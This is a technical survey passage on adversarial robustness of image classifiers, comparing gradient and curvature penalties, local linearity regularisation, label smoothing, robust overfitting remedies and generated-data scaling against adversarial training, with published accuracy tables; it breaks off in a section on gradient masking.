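Some regularisers limit how fast the loss rises as the input changes by penalising the input gradient, the curvature of the loss or its deviation from linearity. Under AutoAttack, the best of them have matched adversarial training or come within a few percentage points of it. A network can satisfy a confidence penalty by shrinking its logits, but this is not enough to satisfy a gradient penalty, because shrinking a confident network's logits makes its loss gradient larger.

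### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested LeCun's old gradient penalty, known as double backpropagation, as a defence. It adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big( L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2 \Big)$$

With a gradient penalty, each update differentiates twice, first to get the input gradient and then to find how the weights affect it. This takes more computation than ordinary training, but it requires no search for adversarial examples, and the network never processes a perturbed image.

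Their accuracy tests used one-step attacks on MNIST, house numbers and letters. The penalised networks resisted examples transferred from other networks, often better than an adversarially trained control at large perturbation budgets, but they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. The control was weak because it had trained on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the penalty as comparable to or better than adversarial training. That may be true of FGSM training at large budgets, but Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training gives no robustness to PGD.

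*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) made a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10. Its control followed Mądry and colleagues' settings, and its tests included gradient-free attacks. Adversarial training was about five points more robust than the best penalised networks at both 2/255 and 8/255, but took more than twice as long.

A related method penalises the gradients of all the logits instead of the gradient of the loss, using the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian as the penalty. Gomes (2022) independently retested this method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* and found little benefit. A tenfold increase in the penalty's weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 4% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 63.5%. A network trained against PGD had 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66% clean accuracy. One likely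 reason is that the sum of squares measures the network's average response to random noise, not its response to the worst-case perturbation. A network can also reduce the sum by scaling its logits down, so the penalty is partly a confidence penalty.

### Curvature regularisation

A small gradient at the image does not guarantee a small gradient nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much this matters for two classes, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that changes the label, $g$ the length of the input gradient, and $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The $L_2$ distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

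$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\nu c} - g}{\nu}$$

With $g = c = 1$, this distance is 0.25 at a curvature of 24 and 0.5 at a curvature of 4. Reducing the gradient to zero but leaving the curvature at 24 raises the bound only to 0.29. A penalty that flattens the loss at the image itself can therefore achieve very little when the curvature is high.

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could therefore skip the search for the most curved direction and use the sign of the gradient instead. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step $h$ away:

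$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

If the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. It was applied during only 20 epochs of fine-tuning, on networks already trained in the ordinary way.

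At a perturbation size of 8/255, a wide residual network trained with CURE kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. On a smaller network, the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. The wide network's accuracy with CURE fell only to 41.1% under 100-step PGD, and was 44.5% under the gradient-free SPSA attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that CURE may trail adversarial training because adversarial training also controls higher-order curvature of the loss, or because their own settings were not the best.

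### Local linearity and its short search

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

No perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| + \Delta(x)$. They penalise both parts:

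$$L(x) + \lambda\,\Delta(x) + \mu\,\big|\delta^*\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. With cross-entropy, the linearity term can be enough by itself. That loss bends as the margin changes, so if it stays almost straight across the whole budget, the logits cannot have changed much, at least when the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability. In practice, the gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

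This method is a hybrid because finding $\delta^*$ takes an inner search, which the input-gradient penalty and CURE do not use. The search can be very short, though. Adversarial training with only one or two PGD steps left CIFAR-10 networks with 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, because their loss surfaces became jagged. Training with the linearity term alone, using two steps, reached 44.5%, close to the 45.9% from adversarial training with four steps.

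On ImageNet at 4/255, the regularised network required only two search steps to reach 47.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It trained in 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where the regularised network required ten search steps and reached 6.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training. The regularised network's clean accuracy was also 13 points lower. These ImageNet tests used 1,000 images and did not include AutoAttack.

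Croce and Hein did run AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 networks:

| CIFAR-10 network, ε ≈ 8/255 | Search during training | Clean accuracy | Originally reported under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, smaller network | No | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, wide network | No | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity | Yes, short | 86.3% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | Yes | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
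| TRADES | Yes | 84.9% | 56.4% | 53.1% |

CURE's accuracy fell by less than three points between the original tests and AutoAttack, about as much as that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Label smoothing had lost far more accuracy when the attacks improved. The network with local linearity regularisation was the only one of the 49 in the survey whose accuracy did not fall. Its original test had been unusually thorough, with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

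How local linearity regularisation compares with adversarial training depends on the baseline. It is almost nine points ahead of Mądry and colleagues' network and about level with TRADES. Qin and colleagues also ran standard adversarial training with their own architecture and a smooth activation function. Under their strongest attack, the resulting network kept 49.8% accuracy, three points less than with local linearity regularisation.

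Gomes's retest is weak evidence that CURE outperforms adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CURE reached 33.5% accuracy and the adversarially trained control 27.5%, but the control's clean accuracy was only 66%. The accuracies are also all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test used about 200 images and had a sampling error of around three points. The retest is more useful as a check for gradient masking. CURE's accuracy was 7 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, and the control's was 7.5 points lower, while a network with catastrophic overfitting fell from 73% to zero.

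### The gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, returned to the plain gradient penalty with a modern network. They used the $L_1$ norm, which matches an $L_\infty$ attacker:

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4}{255}$$

The constant $\sigma = 0.225$ converts pixel changes to the network's input scale. To first order, this objective is equivalent to training on FGSM examples at 6/255. The network was a Swin transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Training started from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs, which took about a week on eight processors. The control started from the same network and used three-step PGD training with the best published recipe.

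| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave 92% of the control's robust accuracy at 4/255 with 63% of the computation. It trailed the control by 4.5 percentage points at 4/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gap at small budgets might be larger if the control had been trained for those budgets. For larger budgets, up to 32/255, they used 100-step PGD instead of AutoAttack. The gap widened at first but stayed below ten points, partly because both networks' accuracy was approaching zero.

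Increasing the penalty's weight to 1.4 and reducing the ordinary loss's weight to 0.6 raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The penalty takes five passes through the network per batch, while the three-step adversarial training it is compared with takes eight. The seven-step training used by Mądry and colleagues would take sixteen, so the saving in computation would be larger.

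The network showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Doubling AutoAttack's gradient steps fooled it on only another 0.02% of images, and adding AutoAttack's optional extra attacks fooled it on another 0.08%. Its accuracy was 63.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under white-box PGD. Fu and colleagues had seen the reverse with label smoothing, where transferred examples lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks did.

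The result also held on a smaller scale. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a residual network trained with the penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for an adversarially trained one. The penalised network was much more accurate on clean images (77.7% against 69.8%), although 69.8% is low for adversarial training on this dataset.

Training the Swin transformer on FGSM examples led to catastrophic overfitting, despite random starts. By epoch 57, the network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM and less than 10% under 100-step PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss at a single perturbed point for each image, so a network can curve its loss surface until it classifies that point correctly. The gradient penalty uses no such point, and training with it showed no similar collapse.

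### Mixup and label smoothing in the baseline

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that all their Swin recipes use mixup with label smoothing unless they state otherwise. Their appendix confirms this for the gradient penalty and adversarial training, both with a smoothing strength of 0.1, but does not list the settings for ordinary training. If the ordinary network was also trained with mixup and mild label smoothing, its 0% accuracy at 1/255 directly shows that they gave no robustness on ImageNet.

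Even then, the test would provide little evidence about smoothing as a defence, because Fu and colleagues used a strength of 0.9 for that purpose. This question does not affect the comparison between the two robust networks, since both used the same mixup and smoothing settings.

### Why earlier gradient penalties did worse

Previous attempts to use gradient penalties on large datasets had produced weak or inconclusive results. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a residual network trained on ImageNet and replaced its ReLU units with GELU or SiLU units, which are similar but have no sharp corner at zero. The change at first reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned every version for three epochs. They then trained copies of each with the gradient penalty and with three-step PGD:

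| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only one under adversarial training. In a ReLU network, the gradients of the logits jump at the borders between linear regions. A small change to the weights can move a border past the image, and the derivative of the penalty does not account for the resulting jump. CURE partly avoids this problem because it compares gradients at two separate inputs, so its penalty includes any jump between them.

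The experiment used one penalty strength for all three activations. ReLU networks failed at this strength, which was needed to compete with adversarial training, but a weaker penalty might still give them some robustness. Even with smooth activations, training could collapse without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, so unsuitable optimiser settings may have caused some of the earlier failures.

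Other work partly supports this. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE with softplus, another smooth version of ReLU, its accuracy under their strongest attack was 45.4%, compared with 37.6% for the published network. But they also changed the learning-rate schedule, and they credit that change with much of the improvement in their retrained networks. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), which penalises sensitivity to misleading cues in the training data, uses GELU because a ReLU network's logits have zero curvature almost everywhere, which would make part of the method's penalty vanish. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature activations also help adversarial training by largely preventing robust accuracy from falling late in training. Low-curvature activations that are not smooth also had this benefit.

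### Gradients that follow edges

Robustness also seems to depend on where in the image the gradient is large. In ordinary Swin networks, the gradient tends to be larger in flat areas than along edges. In the two robust networks, it tends to be larger along edges, and the correlation between gradient size and edge strength is about 0.56, compared with −0.45 in the ordinary network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's size. The network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Aligning only the absolute value of the gradient did not work, because the network learned a gradient that had the right size at each pixel but whose sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next.

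### What happens away from the image

The gradient-penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks had nearly the same loss gradient length and curvature at the clean images. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 in the ordinary network, and the largest curvature averaged 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. Measurements at the clean images therefore cannot explain the gap of 4.5 points.

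Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the networks by moving images step by step towards adversarial examples found by a five-step PGD attack. The penalised network had a lower loss very close to the clean image, but further out its loss was higher and its gradient and curvature had grown faster. One would expect this from a penalty that applies only at the training image.

Penalising the gradient at random nearby points, by training for ten more epochs with Gaussian noise added to the images, raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.04%. The remaining gap in robustness thus seems to come mostly from the particular directions that attacks find, which random noise rarely covers. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Local linearity regularisation, which searches the whole perturbation budget, did much better under AutoAttack than CURE, which uses one nearby point, but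 the two methods also used different architectures and training recipes.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Recent penalties on input derivatives were mostly designed for purposes other than robust accuracy. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises higher-order derivatives and reports a flatter loss and better-calibrated confidence on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy problem. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to stabilise attributions, which are maps of the pixels that a prediction depends on. On a small dataset, its vision transformers did not train reliably and the robustness of their attributions became unpredictable, so the Swin result may not hold on smaller datasets.

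Johnson and Rim do target robust accuracy, and their method needs no input gradients at all. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through a ReLU network and, at each hidden layer, subtract the values before the ReLU from the values after it.
2. Pass that difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result is a vector $\phi_\ell$ with one entry per class.
3. Add a random multiple of $\phi_\ell$ to the logits $z(x)$, and penalise the network if its original prediction $\hat{y}$ becomes less likely.

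The penalty added to the ordinary loss is

$$\lambda \sum_\ell L\big(z(x) + \gamma\phi_\ell,\; \hat{y}\big)$$

with $\gamma$ drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The vectors $\phi_\ell$ describe how the nonlinear part of the network can change the logits. Each has a matching direction in the input, and for their MNIST network there were seven of these. To check that the directions matter, Johnson and Rim removed them from the perturbations that AutoAttack had found against an undefended network. The attack's success rate dropped from 28.0% to 9.2%, whereas removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

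They then compared training methods on MNIST under AutoAttack. The $L_2$ budgets are fractions of each image's own length, and the adversarially trained controls used a budget of 0.075:

| Budget | Ordinary | Their penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| L2, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| L2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
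| L2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| L∞, 0.100 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches 40-step training up to an $L_2$ budget of 0.012. But at that budget ordinary training also kept 99.10% accuracy, only ten test images in 10,000 fewer than the penalty, so the attack is too weak to separate the methods. The results at 0.075 are more informative, because there the penalty provided about four fifths of the gain from 40-step training. Examples transferred from other networks did less damage than white-box attacks, which suggests that the gain is real. At larger budgets the method falls further behind, because the directions it uses describe the network only close to the original image.

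An epoch took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 seconds with 40-step adversarial training. Three-step adversarial training would take about 13.4 seconds, and it kept more accuracy than the penalty at every $L_2$ budget from 0.025 upwards and at every $L_\infty$ budget tested. For about the same computation, three-step training is therefore the better choice on MNIST, except against very small $L_2$ changes.

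## Experiments that combine these methods with adversarial training

Label smoothing and generated images work much better as additions to adversarial training than as replacements for it. When combined with adversarial training, mild smoothing adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and millions of generated images add more than ten. Some combinations also mask gradients, so tests with weak attacks can overestimate their robustness.

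### Label smoothing in a controlled comparison

Small details of the training recipe can change robust accuracy by more than the method under study does. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings of 21 published methods and found them highly inconsistent. They then fixed one recipe for PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and varied one setting at a time. For label smoothing, they used a small residual network and a wide one:

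| Smoothing strength | Small network, PGD | Small network, AutoAttack | Wide network, PGD | Wide network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

All eight smoothed networks beat the unsmoothed ones under AutoAttack, but by at most 0.81 points. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point for each figure, and somewhat less for the difference between two networks tested on the same images. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Pang and colleagues conclude that mild smoothing helps and that too much can reduce robustness. At a strength of 0.4, accuracy is below its peak but still above the unsmoothed baseline.

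The wide network's gains also begin to look larger under PGD than under a stronger attack, a problem seen in earlier work. Its accuracy under PGD keeps rising up to a strength of 0.4, where the gain is 1.03 points under PGD and 0.52 under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues had combined a strength of 0.5 with adversarial training and found a gain of almost six points under PGD and none under their stronger attack.

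The benefit of smoothing also depends on the rest of the training setup. On a larger network with a smooth activation function, a smoothing strength of 0.1 added 0.02 points under AutoAttack, and a strength of 0.2 lost 0.25. Weight decay, an older regulariser that shrinks the weights at every update, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, about seven times the best gain from smoothing, while clean accuracy stayed near 86%. Researchers who compare a smoothed network trained at the higher weight decay with a baseline trained at the lower one could easily credit smoothing with the difference.

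### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often suffer from robust overfitting if training goes on too long. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, typically soon after the learning rate drops. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 in which robust test accuracy reached 47.8% at epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%. Ordinary training generally doesn't show a comparable decline in clean accuracy.

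The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early and keep the best checkpoint. Pang and colleagues note that early stopping alone improves plain PGD training about as much as almost all the methods proposed up to then, including TRADES. A new method therefore has to beat the baseline's best checkpoint, because beating its final one may only mean that the method delays overfitting.

Softer labels plausibly reduce the problem because the loss is lowest at a finite margin, so memorising the last few attacked training images lowers it less. Distillation, where the soft labels come from another network, seems to help more than uniform smoothing. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10.

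### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel detector raises the logits of both classes. On a picture of a car, any probability given to "truck" adds to the loss, but the wheels still help distinguish the car from birds, frogs and most other classes. They hypothesise that during adversarial training a model first learns such shared features and later discards them to reduce the training loss further, which hurts accuracy on new images.

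To measure this, they take the last layer of the network and multiply each feature's activation by its weight for the correct class. They average these products over the attacked test images of each class to get one vector per class. The cosine between two vectors measures how much the two classes rely on the same features. They then add up the positive cosines over all 90 ordered pairs of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 run, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. With distillation, the best and final checkpoints were nearly alike.

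They also analyse a toy problem with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. All features have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ when present. A linear model gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones, and training minimises the average worst-case gap between the best rival's logit and the correct one, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Before that penalty, the loss works out as

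$$-w_1(\mu - 2\varepsilon) - w_2\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\varepsilon\Big)$$

The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ arises because the loss uses whichever rival class scores highest by chance. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$, while $w_1$ stays positive up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu$. Yet for any positive $w_1$, raising $w_2$ towards $w_1$ makes a correct answer under attack more likely. Label smoothing keeps $w_2$ above zero at larger values of $\varepsilon$ because it rewards giving the rival classes some probability, which only shared features can supply in this model.

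However, the theorem uses uniform smoothing, while the main experiment uses distillation, whose labels can put extra probability on "truck" for a picture of a car. Uniform smoothing at a strength of 0.2 gives every wrong class a probability of only about 0.02, whether or not it resembles the correct class, which may be why it helps less. The measure of shared features also doesn't reliably indicate robustness on its own. The final network scored about half as high on this measure as the network at epoch 10 but was more robust, with 42.5% accuracy under attack compared with 36.9%. Losing shared features may accompany overfitting without being its main cause.

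### Smoothing the hardest images most

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images. They rank images by difficulty, measured by how often the network misclassifies them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

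Training on the hard images alone gave a starker result. After ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 images, a network classified 77.60% of clean test images correctly, almost as many as after training on the easiest 10,000. After adversarial training on the same hard images, clean accuracy was 19.92%, and robust accuracy was 8.68%, worse than guessing. Adversarial training on the easiest 10,000 gave a robust accuracy of 39.56%.

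Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising them. As evidence, they show that a network can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the hardest 5,000 images if it trains on them, but gets 0% if it does not. The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose these images for being misclassified. A network that has never trained on them would probably get most of them wrong even without an attack.

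Their remedy keeps the hard images but softens their labels. It works as follows:

1. Train adversarially in the usual way for 90 of 110 epochs and count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
2. Rescale the counts to a difficulty score $s$ between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
3. For the remaining epochs, set the correct class's target to $1-(1-\lambda)s$ and divide the rest evenly among the wrong classes.

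With $\lambda = 0.5$, their usual value for CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its hard label, one of middling difficulty gets a target of 0.75 and the hardest gets 0.5. The average target is about 0.9, so they compared the method with uniform smoothing at 0.9. Their strongest test was adaptive auto attack, a later attack than AutoAttack that adapts its random starts and abandons images that look too hard to break:

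| Dataset and training at ε ≈ 8/255 | No smoothing | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.08% | 54.64% | 54.02% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.05% | 29.01% | 27.83% | 29.68% |
| STL-10, PGD training | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |
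| STL-10, TRADES | 33.16% | 34.91% | 33.99% | 36.06% |

STL-10 is a small dataset of larger photographs. Smoothing by difficulty helped in all six of these cases, while uniform smoothing helped in three and hurt in three. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, smoothing by difficulty kept its lead under a gradient-free attack and under an attack that includes margin decomposition (54.07% against 51.93%).

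The method still worked at $\lambda = 0.1$, where robust accuracy was 53.92%. With ten classes, that setting gives the hardest image a target of 0.1 for every class, so the target no longer indicates the correct class. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring labels that the network could only memorise.

In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes. They replaced a uniform smoothing strength of 0.2 with 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Accuracy under PGD on the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

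The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues treat all images of a class alike and aim to even out accuracy across classes, so their method improves hard classes largely by making easy ones worse. Lee and colleagues single out individual images, and their method raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on the five hardest classes and by 1 point on the five easiest. A classifier might benefit from both methods, with firmer labels for typical cats and softer ones for unrecognisable cats, but neither paper tests this.

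### Adversarial training on generated images

Another explanation for robust overfitting is simply that the training set is too small. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and generative models offer a way to get it without collecting new photographs. The usual procedure for CIFAR-10 is:

1. Train a generative model on the original 50,000 training images and nothing else.
2. Draw a large number of new images from it, often millions.
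3. Label them with an ordinary classifier trained on the real images, unless the generator already produces images of a requested class.
4. Mix real and generated images in each training batch.
5. Attack every image in the batch, whether real or generated, and update the weights on the results.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reported 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, against perturbations of up to 8/255. That was almost nine points above the previous best result obtained without extra real photographs. On CIFAR-100 it reported 33.49%, a gain of 3.29 points.

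Better generators then raised the figures further. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps. According to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), that work trained on batches of 30% real and 70% generated images, and its smallest generated set held the one million images, out of five million, that an ordinary classifier labelled most confidently. Such filtering probably removes malformed images, but it may also remove unusual ones that a robust classifier could learn from.

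Robust overfitting almost disappeared with 20 million generated images. A wide residual network trained for 1,600 epochs had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack at its best and final checkpoints, with 67.14% at one and 67.10% at the other. The run by Wei and colleagues, which used a smaller network and only real images, had lost more than five points between its best epoch and its last.

### Scaling up

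Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much more there is to gain. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, which they measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator. Their seven sets of images had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss can be written as

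$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{d}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it. The fit puts this floor at 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and at 0.48 for a perfect one.

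Image quality also affects how best to spend a computing budget. With the worst images, most of any increase should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used:

| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Clean | AutoAttack |
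|---|---|---|
| Best network from *Better Diffusion Models*, 267 million parameters | no figure | 70.69% |
| Same training computation, 79 million parameters | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Generated images only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| Largest run, 500 million training samples | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last three rows come from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their largest run set a record on this test in 2024, more than two and a half points above the 71.07% another group had reached by changing the network's architecture. It combined most of the techniques discussed here: a ten-step attack on every training image, the TRADES loss, label smoothing at 0.1 and generated data.

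Further scaling looks unpromising because the fitted curves level off near 90% accuracy, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. To see why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have recognised all the other attacked images. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

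Three people from the same team are a small sample, and an extrapolated curve may not hold if methods change. Still, both results suggest that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing the remaining gap by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

### What the data and the attack each contribute

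For the network trained only on generated images, synthetic data replaced the real photographs, but training still applied the ten-step attack to every image. The result therefore does not show that synthetic data can replace adversarial training.

Comparing similar networks gives a rough idea of how much robustness comes from using attacks during training and how much from extra data. Ordinary training leaves a CIFAR-10 network with about 0% accuracy under strong attacks at 8/255. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network with TRADES on real images alone, and it reached 54.08%. In their tests of a closely related method with one million generated images, the same architecture reached 57.26%. In *Better Diffusion Models*, it reached 67.1% with 20 million better images and much longer training. On these figures, using attacks during training accounts for more than 50 points and the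 extra data for about 13. The split is approximate because the training recipes differ in other ways and Lee and colleagues' figures come from adaptive auto attack.

There is also little reason to expect generated images to give robustness without an attack during training. A perfect generator would supply more images like the real ones, and ordinary training on many real images doesn't make a classifier robust. The ordinary network in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments had 0% accuracy at 1/255, although ImageNet has over a million training images. The closest test of generated images without an attack on the classifier is JEM, the combined classifier and generative model, which showed some robustness at 4/255 but little at 8/255.

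The labels point the same way. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that together explain why generated data helps adversarial training:

- The ordinary classifier that supplies the labels is accurate enough.
- The generator rarely produces images that happen to be adversarial for that classifier.
- It produces realistic images often enough.

The classifier that supplies the labels is not robust, but its labels are reliable at the generated images. Training against the attack then teaches the new network to extend each label to every point within the perturbation budget. Without the attack, the new network would mainly learn to agree with a classifier that isn't robust. The second condition is needed because the new network would extend a wrong label on one generated image to that image's whole neighbourhood.

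*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports that even adding random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Such images show the network little about what cats or trucks look like, but they give the attack more inputs to perturb and the training more points at which to flatten the network's response.

### Combinations that inflate the score

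Adversarial training reduces the risk of gradient masking but does not remove it, especially when another term or a softer label changes the objective. One of Lee and colleagues' datasets shows this clearly. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, they combined smoothing with PGD training:

| SVHN, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD | Adaptive auto attack |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 52.88% | 35.20% |
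| Uniform smoothing | 66.20% | 38.44% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 76.53% | 42.01% |

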